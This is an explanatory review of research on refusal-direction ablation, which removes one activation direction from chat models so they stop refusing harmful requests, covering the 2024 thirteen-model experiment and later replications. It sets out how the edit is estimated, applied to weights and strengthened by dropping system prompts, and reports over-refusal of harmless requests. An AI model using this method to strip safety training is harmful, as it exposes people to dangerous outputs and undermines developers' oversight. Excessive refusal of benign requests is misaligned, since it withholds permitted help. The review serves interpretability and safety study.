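# Refusal-direction ablation as a large, low-variance and widely replicated effect

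## Refusal, activation directions and the size of an experimental effect

When researchers remove one particular direction from a chat model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text), the model mostly stops refusing harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed this in thirteen open models, and also that adding the same direction makes a model refuse harmless requests.

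Some argue that experiments in alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as intended, have small, noisy effects and are therefore harder to score than experiments on capabilities. This worry is partly supported by work on steering, which means changing activations along chosen directions in order to change behaviour. Steering often gives uneven results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports useful average effects for many behaviours, but the effects vary widely between prompts, and on some prompts the behaviour moves the wrong way. Refusal-direction ablation looks like a counterexample, but judging whether it is one requires some knowledge of what the edit does and what could change its result.

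### How chat models learn to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Refusal comes mostly from later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example requests with the answers they want and adjust its weights to make each token of those answers more probable. If some examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse similar requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a training mix with only about 5% refusals was often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts.

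Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, making the better response more probable relative to the worse one. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to the same base models. Harmful prompts, some of them disguised to avoid a refusal, drew a harmful answer from Google's Gemma-2-9B 72.1% of the time before this training, 31.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 0.0% after preference optimisation. The refusal rate on harmless prompts with alarming wording also rose, from 0.4% to 36.0% with fine-tuning and to 31.6% with preference optimisation.

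Developers have traditionally treated refusal as a yes-or-no decision. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI trained its models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. When they asked o3, a model trained this way, for the same pyrotechnic calculations in two different wordings, it fully answered the neutral request and refused the more suspicious one in a single sentence. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a cautious partial answer can earn credit. Arditi and colleagues edited models that predate this change.

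### The residual stream and what a direction is

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token as the residual stream: the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. A layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back in two steps:

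x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. Because each layer gets its input only from the stream, an edit to it can affect all later computation.

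A model represents a concept as a direction if how far an activation lies along some fixed line tracks the concept. In the textbook example from word vectors, king − queen is approximately man − woman, so roughly the same step leads from male to female in both pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of this idea, in which every concept a model uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, because a defender can always reply that a concept that fails the test wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to a particular model, a location inside it, a concept and a dataset.

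The choice of concept can matter a great deal. One experiment in their survey used a model trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. A linear probe, a simple classifier based on a direction in the model's activations, distinguished black discs from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the researchers used the probe to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's.

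A probe can find information in the residual stream that has no effect on the model's output. To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

### Estimating a direction, removing it and adding it

The refusal direction starts from a subtraction called difference-in-means:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Each mean is the average activation over a set of prompts, taken at the same place in the model. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate vectors this way and picked the one with the best effect on refusal in separate prompts. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes what the vector does to the model's behavior, and they acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead.

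Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. In this invented example, two harmful prompts give the activations (13, 9) and (5, 15), and two harmless prompts give (10, 5) and (2, 11). The harmful mean is (9, 12) and the harmless mean is (6, 8), so the difference is r = (3, 4). This vector has length 5, and dividing by that length gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1.

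Directional ablation sets the component of an activation along r̂ to zero:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx is the component of x along r̂. For the harmful prompt at (13, 9), it is 0.6 × 13 + 0.8 × 9 = 15. Multiplying r̂ by 15 gives (9, 12), and subtracting that from (13, 9) leaves (4, −3). For the harmless prompt at (10, 5), the component is 10, and subtracting (6, 8) also leaves (4, −3). The two prompts differed only along r̂, so after ablation every later layer processes them identically. In a real model, prompts also differ along thousands of other dimensions, and ablation doesn't change those differences. Arditi and colleagues apply the operation at every layer and every token, since otherwise a later layer could write the direction back into the stream.

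In the example, ablation sets every activation's component along r̂ to 0, while harmless prompts sit at 10, so an ablated harmful prompt does not match an average harmless one. The edited activation may be unlike any that arises when the model runs normally, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing such edits on many prompts and against controls.

Activation addition goes the other way:

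x′ = x + r

Adding (3, 4) to the harmless activation (10, 5) gives (13, 9), exactly where one of the harmful prompts was.

Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction in order to refuse, and addition tests whether the direction is enough to cause a refusal when nothing in the request calls for one. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient, but the experiments don't quite support claims that strong. Ablation is evidence of necessity only for the kind of prompts tested, and addition is evidence of sufficiency only in the contexts where someone tried it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also notes that a sufficient component needn't be the only one, because other pathways may produce the same behaviour.

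Adding a direction can induce a behaviour even when ablating that direction doesn't fully remove it. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, extracted a direction for a behaviour other than refusal in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Adding it raised the behaviour from 0% of responses to 86%. Ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half but left a good deal of the behaviour in place. A random direction of the same length changed nothing, so general disruption of the activations doesn't explain the result.

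### Measuring the effect

Effect size here means a difference between two rates. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts before ablation and 5 of the same 100 afterwards (invented numbers), the effect is 90 percentage points.

The effect in the example is large relative to the sampling noise. With N prompts and a refusal rate of p, the standard error from sampling the prompts is about √(p(1−p)/N). In the example, this is 2.2 points for each rate and 3.1 points for the difference, even without accounting for the use of the same prompts both times. The effect is about 29 times its standard error. By comparison, a drop from 50% to 45% on 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 7 points, larger than the effect itself, and would need roughly 760 prompts to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.

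Using the same prompts in both conditions can make smaller effects much easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a coding test with 164 problems. If two models' scores are treated as unrelated, they have to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers this threshold to 2–4 points. An ablation experiment can use this pairing without extra work, since the edited and unedited models can answer identical prompts.

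Percentage points also treat all parts of the scale alike, although a move from 5% to 0% may mean more than one from 50% to 45%. Jalal-Kamali uses Cohen's h to allow for this:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The drop from 50% to 45% gives an h of 0.10, and the drop from 5% to 0% gives 0.45. The invented ablation result gives 2.24, and the maximum possible h is π, or about 3.14.

### What can vary

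An experiment on a model has at least five sources of variance: the prompts, the decoding, the training seed, the scorer and the choice of model.

The choice of prompts matters because some requests are close to the limit of what a model will refuse. Larsen (2025) tested open chat models on 876 harmful prompts in *The Instability of Safety*, using 20 sampling configurations for each prompt. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label (refusal, partial answer or compliance). 89.3% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A test set with a high proportion of copyright requests would therefore make refusal look much less stable.

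Decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text, usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Across Larsen's configurations, between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label at least once, depending on the model. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, 5–12% still changed because of small differences in hardware arithmetic and inconsistent labelling. Arditi and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, which makes results consistent but hides cases where the model was nearly undecided between refusing and answering.

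The training seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Ablation involves no training, and the 2024 experiment used finished models, each from a single run, but experiments that do train a model have to account for the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. The spread can be much smaller. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), five repeats of further training on a model with refusal ablated, all from the same starting point, ended with refusal rates between 0.13 and 0.16. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on an unrelated training problem, treats this kind of repeat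 as the control condition, with the old recipe run twice before any difference is credited to a new one. There the variation between training runs was roughly double the ordinary sampling error.

The scorer determines what counts as a refusal. It may be a list of stock phrases or a judge, meaning a language model that labels another model's responses. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, traced 43.8% of the variance in a safety benchmark's average score to the panel of judges and less than 0.5% to prompt wording. Larsen had two judges label the same responses, and their labels matched 89.1% of the time. Most of the responses were plain refusals, so many matches would be expected by chance. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

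The choice of model may matter most for this experiment. Nguyen and colleagues found that the refusal direction depends on the training method, even when the base model is the same. It is hard to guess in advance how much of the total variance comes from the model. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) attribute 41% of the variance in originality to the choice of model and 36% to the prompt, but the prompt's share falls to 4% for the number of ideas produced. Those figures don't carry over to refusal, but they suggest that the sources of variance need to be measured separately for each behaviour.

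If refusal ablation is "near-deterministic", refusals should drop by about the same amount when someone draws new prompts, raises the temperature, retrains the model with another seed, changes the judge or picks a different model. Each of these five changes needs its own test. Rerunning the same weights on the same prompts with greedy decoding shows little, because the results would hardly change between runs even if the ablation had no effect.

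## The 2024 experiment on thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues published their experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in December 2024. They ran one procedure on thirteen chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The experiment mainly tests one of the five sources of variance, the choice of model.

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Safety training |
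|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Yi Chat | 01.AI | 6, 34 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Gemma IT | Google | 2, 7 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-2 Chat | Meta | 7, 13, 70 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama-3 Instruct | Meta | 8, 70 | Preference optimisation |

The mix of training methods is useful because Nguyen and colleagues found that the refusal direction depends on the method. An effect that appears in both groups probably isn't specific to one developer's training process. But models in the same family share most of their training data and methods, so the sample is closer to five independent tests than to thirteen.

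### From attention heads to a direction

The project began as a search for the attention heads behind refusal. (A head is one of the units that work in parallel inside an attention layer.) In *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*, posted in December 2023, Arditi and Obeso copied the outputs of six heads from a run on a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one, which made the model refuse the harmless request.

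When they disabled the same heads on a harmful prompt, the model still refused. Arditi concluded, in a comment on the post, that other pathways could also trigger refusal. But subtracting the average "refusal signal" of those heads did get past the refusal. This suggests that the model could refuse without those heads, but that the signal they wrote into the residual stream mattered wherever it came from.

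The team then spent part of the winter trying to trace the whole refusal circuit. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a forum post from 27 April, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report that they found the circuit's rough outlines but learned little from them, so they switched from studying components to studying directions. In a later, unsigned comment on the post, the project's supervisor, evidently Neel Nanda, calls this a fallback idea. He already considered it standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions, and didn't expect the paper to be a big deal.

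Earlier researchers had also used steering. According to the forum post, Zou and colleagues added a "harmfulness" direction to the open model Vicuna 13B in 2023, which raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. They reported no results on getting past refusals. Also in 2023, Rimsky and colleagues extracted a refusal direction from pairs of multiple-choice answers. Steering with this direction changed the model's multiple-choice answers but did not stop the model from refusing when it wrote freely.

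The new step was to ablate the direction rather than subtract a fixed amount of it. Suppose two harmful prompts have components of 15 and 5 along the refusal direction and a harmless prompt has a component of 0 (invented numbers). Subtracting 10 from each leaves 5, −5 and −10, so one harmful prompt keeps some of the signal and the harmless prompt gets a value it would never normally have. Ablation sets all three to 0, which leaves the harmless prompt unchanged. In the models the team looked at, most harmless prompts had a component close to zero, which led them to try ablation.

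### Choosing one direction per model

Arditi and colleagues computed each model's candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They drew the harmful prompts from existing collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used another 32 prompts of each kind to choose among the candidates, and removed any prompt that overlapped with the test sets.

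A chat template puts a few fixed tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. At those tokens, the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. The researchers took a difference-in-means at each of these tokens in every layer, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would give 160 candidate directions.

To rank them cheaply, they looked at the probability that a reply would open with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", instead of generating full replies. The winner was the candidate whose ablation lowered this probability most on the harmful validation prompts. It also had to pass three checks:

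- Adding the direction to harmless prompts had to make a refusal more likely than not.
- Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts almost unchanged.
- It could not come from the last layers, where a direction may stand for little more than the word "I".

The third check matters most for interpretation because a researcher could lower the refusal rate by blocking the words "I cannot" at the output, without learning anything about how the model decides to refuse.

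Picking the best of many candidate directions by their scores on 32 prompts tends to overstate the chosen direction's effect on those prompts. The results below avoid this bias because they come from separate prompts. They are still for the best direction found, and a typical candidate would presumably do worse.

Estimating the direction seems to need little data. The team used 512 prompts of each kind for the forum post and reports that 32 also gave good results. If so, using a different sample of prompts should not change the outcome much.

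### Refusals before and after ablation

The main test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a benchmark for jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse). The instructions cover ten categories, including fraud, malware, harassment and physical harm, but not copyright. Larsen found most copyright requests unstable, so refusal probably looks somewhat steadier on this test set than it would on a broader one.

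Arditi and colleagues gave each response two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the response contains a phrase from a list of stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a classifier made by Meta, labels the response safe. The scores can differ because a response can contain none of the stock phrases and still be harmless.

Without any edit, the models refused nearly all the instructions. After ablation, refusals fell and unsafe answers rose in all thirteen. Arditi and colleagues show most of these results as charts, but they give exact figures for Llama-3 8B:

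| Llama-3 8B, 100 harmful instructions | Before ablation | After ablation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.94 |
| Safety score | 0.97 | 0.15 | −0.82 |

The drop in refusals is about 39 times its standard error from sampling the prompts. Cohen's h is 2.49 for the refusal score and 2.00 for the safety score, both very large effects by the standards of almost any experimental field. Even a test on ten prompts would almost certainly detect a true effect of this size.

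After ablation, one of the 100 responses contained a refusal phrase but 15 were safe, so at least 14 safe responses contained no refusal phrase. Some of these may be vague or useless answers, and others may be refusals in words that the phrase list missed. The refusal score alone therefore overstates the rise in harmful compliance.

Greedy decoding gave one response per instruction in each condition, so the standard error above covers only the choice of prompts.

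### Adding the direction to harmless requests

For the reverse test, the researchers added the refusal direction while the models processed 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. They added it only at the layer it came from, but at every token, including generated ones. The models began to refuse requests they would normally answer.

The forum post includes two examples from Gemma 7B, which the team picked for being fun. When asked for five books on machine learning, the model replied that providing them would be unethical and potentially harmful. When asked why gamification matters in education, it replied that gamification is harmful and has no place there. The second reply addresses the question but condemns its subject, so it isn't quite a refusal. This fits the team's caution that the direction may represent something like "harm" rather than refusal.

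In the published experiment, this test is not fully independent of how the direction was chosen, because every candidate had to induce refusals on the validation prompts. This is less of a problem in the forum version, where the team chose each direction only for its effect on harmful prompts. Adding the same direction still had the opposite effect, inducing refusals on 128 harmless prompts, which would be a strange coincidence if the direction had little to do with refusal.

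They found this result unsurprising given earlier work, although the increase was far larger than the 8 points in Vicuna. The strength of the edit may explain part of the difference. The added amount matched what a typical harmful prompt produces, and it was present throughout the reply.

### The system-prompt gap

The least consistent results come from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests. Its scorer checks whether each response carries out the request, and the attack success rate is the share of responses that do. Arditi and colleagues tested six models on 159 of its prompts.

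For this test they built the edit into the models' weights instead of applying it as the models ran. Removing a component is a linear operation, so removing it once from the weights that produce a layer's output is mathematically equivalent to removing it from the output every time.

HarmBench's rules call for testing each model with its default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. Anyone with a model's weights can leave this prompt out, so the researchers ran the test with and without it.

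| Model | Attack success with default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made a difference of 54 to 59 points for the Llama-2 models and 1 to 10 points for the Qwen models. The Qwen differences could be mostly noise, because sampling 159 prompts gives a standard error of about 4.5 points if the two runs are treated as independent.

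Arditi and colleagues conjecture that the edit removes a model's own tendency to refuse but leaves its ability to follow instructions intact. Llama-2's default system prompt contains lengthy instructions to be safe and avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, which the edited model can still follow. Qwen's default prompt only describes the model as a helpful assistant, so the edited model has no safety instructions to follow.

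This explanation fits the pattern well. If it is right, a model can refuse for at least two reasons, either because training gave it a tendency to or because someone has just told it to. But Llama-2's training may also have made it unusually responsive to system prompts, and the six pairs of scores can't separate the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of other differences between the models.

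Default system prompts also make the effect look less consistent across models. With them, attack success ranges from 4.4% for Llama-2 70B to 84.3%, a spread of 80 points, compared with 19 points without them. Testing only Llama-2 70B under HarmBench's standard rules would have suggested that ablation barely works.

Even without a system prompt, the scorer found no harmful answer to between a fifth and two-fifths of the prompts, which also suggests that the edit changes harmful compliance less than it changes refusal. On HarmBench, the edit compared well with other general jailbreaks, meaning those that need no tailoring to individual requests. On the Qwen models it did about as well as GCG, which searches for a separate attack string for every prompt.

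### Side effects on other abilities

A badly damaged model might also stop refusing because it no longer produces coherent text. To check for this, Arditi and colleagues compared the original and edited models on four standard benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, ARC contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains math word problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions.

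In the largest model of each family, the scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K moved by at most 1.5 points, some up and some down. Of all the models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had a score on any of these benchmarks outside the original model's 99% confidence interval. General damage to the models therefore can't explain the loss of refusals.

TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest ones. The researchers note that some of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. An unedited model may score well on such questions by declining to endorse false claims, and the edit may make it less likely to decline. The drop would then be a by-product of removing refusal, but the direction could also represent a wider caution about dubious claims. The two explanations can't be distinguished from the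 benchmark scores alone.

The side effects are small partly because the selection procedure had already discarded any candidate direction that noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts. Those prompts were ordinary Alpaca instructions, however, so the stable results on exams and mathematics are further evidence that ablation does little other damage.

### A model that nobody had edited

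All such edits can push activations into states that never arise in normal use. One further analysis addresses this weakness by using adversarial suffixes, which are strings of apparent gibberish that make a model answer a harmful request when a user adds them to the end. The user changes only the input and doesn't edit the model's weights or activations directly. If the refusal direction matters in ordinary operation, a suffix that works should weaken the signal along it.

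In Qwen 1.8B, adding the adversarial suffix to a harmful request reduced the component along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The adversarial suffix also made the attention heads that contribute most to this direction attend less to the harmful request and more to the suffix.

This is good evidence that the direction is part of how the model normally refuses, but it comes from a single suffix tested on the smallest of the thirteen models. The authors list this among their limitations.

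### What the authors claim

Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as more of an "existence proof" of such a direction than a careful study of how best to extract one. Finding one direction that works in each model is enough to prove existence, and searching through many candidates is a fair way to find it. This approach is less suited to estimating how large an effect another team would get with different selection rules.

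They also warn that the result may not hold for larger models, proprietary models or models trained in other ways, and that every measure of a chat model's coherence is flawed. They don't claim to know how a model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how the direction then produces a refusal.

Later work has tested the finding in settings that the 2024 experiment did not cover. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) extends it to 14 languages, while *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal.

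## Where the result has been reproduced and where it weakens

All thirteen results from 2024 came from one team. Others have since repeated the procedure on new models, which tests how large and how steady the effect is. It has also been extended to new settings, such as other languages and models that reason in writing before they answer, which tests how general the effect is. Members of the public have edited models and posted them online, which is mainly evidence of how easy the edit is. Many of them, and some researchers, call the edit "abliteration".

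### Repeats on newer models

Reblitz-Richardson ran the closest replication in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (September 2026), estimating a refusal direction by difference-in-means in three chat models that the 2024 team had not tested and removing it from their weights. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 1.000 to 0.000 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.575 to 0.000 in Ai2's OLMo-3 7B, but only from 0.900 to 0.475 in Llama-3.1 8B.

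The drop in OLMo is smaller than the one in Qwen because OLMo refused less before ablation. Its starting rate also depends on the test. The unedited model refused 25% of a set that included borderline requests, and 62% of the harmful set when Reblitz-Richardson used a different test setup. The refusal rate can't fall by more than its starting value, so comparing models requires the rates from both before and after ablation.

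Sampling noise can't explain the Llama result. The smallest test set that could produce these rates has 40 requests, and even then the remaining refusal rate of 0.475 would be about six standard errors above zero. A better explanation may be that Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction at a single layer, while Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer in 2024. The every-layer edit left refusals at 0.01 in Llama-3 8B, a slightly older model of the same size. In Llama-3.1, other layers may add the direction back after a single-layer edit. But a single layer was enough in Qwen and OLMo, so the models seem to differ in how much such an edit reduces refusals.

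The edit also did more damage in Llama, where accuracy on 48 questions of moral judgement fell from 0.75 to 0.604. Removing random directions of the same size left it at about 0.747. In OLMo and Qwen, the changes were within the range that random directions produced. At half strength, the edit had already lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points, while the refusal rate was still 0.90. The direction in Llama therefore seems to carry something besides refusal.

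When Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction from OLMo's activations at one layer, instead of from the weights, the refusal rate rose from 0.62 to 0.78 rather than falling. OLMo switched from compliance to refusal on 33 of the 100 requests and from refusal to compliance on 17, although in all 17 it agreed to help and then steered away from the request. The same test with five random directions changed none of the 100 decisions, so the direction clearly matters to OLMo's refusals.

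Harmless prompts in OLMo may sit well below zero along the direction, unlike most of those in the 2024 models. If so, setting every component to zero would move them towards refusal, which could explain the rise. But the two OLMo edits also acted at different depths, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Larger comparisons with other versions of the edit

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found much more variation between models. Young used a program that searches for the version of the edit that removes the most refusals while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. Eight edited models still refused between 2 (Zephyr 7B) and 54 (StableLM 2 12B) of 100 harmful prompts, with Llama-3.1 8B at 24 and Qwen2.5 7B at 42.

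These counts aren't effect sizes, because they come from one run per model and Young gives no refusal rates for the unedited models. The missing rates matter most for Zephyr. Its developers trained it without explicit attention to safety, so it may have refused few of the prompts before it was edited.

The refusal counts are probably also too high. Young's scorer looked for a list of words and phrases that included "illegal" and "unethical", so it counted an answer as a refusal if it supplied the harmful content along with a warning. On a separate set of 900 responses, this method classed 72.2% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier classed 95.7% that way. In the 2024 experiment, the phrase list seemed to make the opposite error, missing safe responses that contained no stock refusal. The direction of the error evidently depends on the phrases in the list and on how the edited model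 writes.

Two of Young's models also appear in Reblitz-Richardson's September 2026 test. Qwen2.5 7B kept more refusals than Llama-3.1 8B in Young's comparison, but in Reblitz-Richardson's test it lost all of them while Llama kept about half. Neither study alone is enough to conclude that one model family resists the edit. Resistance seems to depend on the combination of model, edit, prompts and scorer.

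The largest comparison covers 24 open models from ten developers, with between 0.6 billion and about a trillion parameters. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, report average drops in refusal of only 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the subject of the request:

| Subject | Mean change in refusal (points) | Median change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | −22.3 | −17.0 |
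| Cybercrime | −15.5 | −11.5 |
| Harassment | −14.0 | −10.0 |
| Chemical and biological | −13.3 | −8.0 |
| Illegal activities | −12.3 | −6.5 |
| Copyright | −8.2 | −5.0 |

Ablating the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by 38.9 points in Qwen3 8B and 1.4 points in the larger Qwen3 14B, but did not change it in Mistral-Large. Some models refused more copyright requests after ablation.

Hadetskyi and colleagues were trying to remove refusals about cybersecurity and keep the rest, so their result is not the serious failure to replicate that it first appears to be. Their harmful and harmless prompts therefore covered the same technical topics, and they edited at most 30% of each model's layers. In early trials with a general set of prompts, refusal collapsed across all subjects, which is much closer to the 2024 result. They also note that other methods remove refusals from models that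 looked resistant in their test, though across all subjects.

The choice of contrasting prompts may explain much of the weakness. If harmful and harmless prompts share a topic, their average activations differ less, and subtracting one average from the other may capture less of whatever triggers refusal. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, reports that Petrov found no working refusal direction when the harmless prompts were matched by topic. Young's own tests found that newer releases are not uniformly more resistant to refusal removal than older ones.

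The test prompts mattered just as much. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that refusals by Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, fell from 100% to 7% on their own cybersecurity prompts, but only from 88% to 51% on cybercrime prompts from established benchmarks. They observed that the edited models complied less readily the more a request differed from the prompts used to estimate the refusal direction. Experiments that draw their estimation and test prompts from similar sources will therefore tend to overstate the effect on harmful requests in general.

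### Gemma-2

The 2024 experiment included Google's first Gemma models but not Gemma-2, where the effect of a one-direction edit depends on the layer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2 9B into components, one tied to harmful requests and another to requests about the model itself. Ablating the harm-related component at an early layer barely raised compliance with harmful requests (by 0.05 on the study's scale). Ablating it at a late layer raised compliance by 0.75, with a wide confidence interval from 0.15 to 1.50. The late edit also changed how refusals were worded, replacing first-person statements that the model can't help with impersonal warnings that a request is dangerous.

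This is weak evidence that Gemma-2 resists the original procedure, because the edit removed one component at one layer. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a more direct test, which included Gemma-2 9B, and reports that ablating a single direction suppressed refusals broadly across categories and models. That direction was estimated from a mixture of eleven kinds of refusal, not all of them about safety. A small effect from a partial edit of Gemma-2 shouldn't count as a failure of the 2024 result.

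### Other languages

If the refusal direction represents something about the request rather than its English wording, a direction estimated from English prompts should also work in other languages. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* tests this using harmful and harmless English prompts and their machine translations into 13 other languages. Ablating the English direction removed nearly all refusals in the other languages. Directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in every language tested.

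The exception was Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, in which the model already complied with many harmful requests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The unedited model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

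In Belarusian, ablating the English direction raised compliance from 0.24 to 0.99. In Bashkir and Tajik, there was little room for an increase, so Ivanova divided each change by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the compliance rate. A Δ of 1 means ablation removed every remaining refusal, and 0 means it had no effect. For the English direction in Belarusian, Δ is (0.99 − 0.24) / 0.76, or about 0.99. The measure becomes erratic when the starting rate is high. Ablating the Bashkir direction in Bashkir lowered compliance from 0.88 to 0.72, which gives a Δ of −1.30 because compliance could have risen by only 12 points.

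Directions estimated from Bashkir and Tajik worked poorly even without this complication. Ablating them left compliance with English requests at 0.06 and 0.33, whereas ablating the Belarusian direction brought it to 0.93. One would expect this from difference-in-means, because a model that rarely refuses in Bashkir has similar activations for harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts, so subtracting one average from the other leaves mostly noise.

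Activation addition was also weaker in these languages. Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, but only from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. The cross-language result is therefore strong for languages in which the model already refuses, but researchers can't assume it holds for the rest. Ivanova tested only one model, so the boundary may differ in other models.

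### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer. The 2024 procedure took the direction from the tokens just before the reply, but a reasoning model can still change whether it will refuse while writing its chain of thought.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four reasoning models. Arditi was also the lead author of the 2024 paper, so the study extends the original work but is not an independent check. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain varied much less than answers to the same prompt overall, so the chain itself affects whether the model refuses. In one example, a model complied almost fully over 15 continuations of one opening sentence and refused in all 15 continuations of another with nearly the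 same meaning.

The researchers then estimated one refusal direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ablating either one reduced refusals in all four models. The researchers tested the models on 487 held-out prompts and counted a prompt as refused when its answers averaged below 0.4 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. The unedited models refused between 29.8% and 93.4% of the prompts. Ablating the chain-of-thought direction lowered this to at most 7.5%, and ablating the prompt direction lowered it to at most 10.1%.

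These are large drops, but the prompts included many borderline requests. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, average compliance after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. Both extremes came from the DeepSeek Llama model, with 0.29 for the prompt direction and 0.89 for the chain-of-thought direction, though the prompt direction produced more compliance in the other three models. The standard deviations were between 0.28 and 0.49, and the maximum possible on this scale is about 0.5, so many of the edited models' answers complied either almost fully or not at all. The effect varied much more than in the 2024 result.

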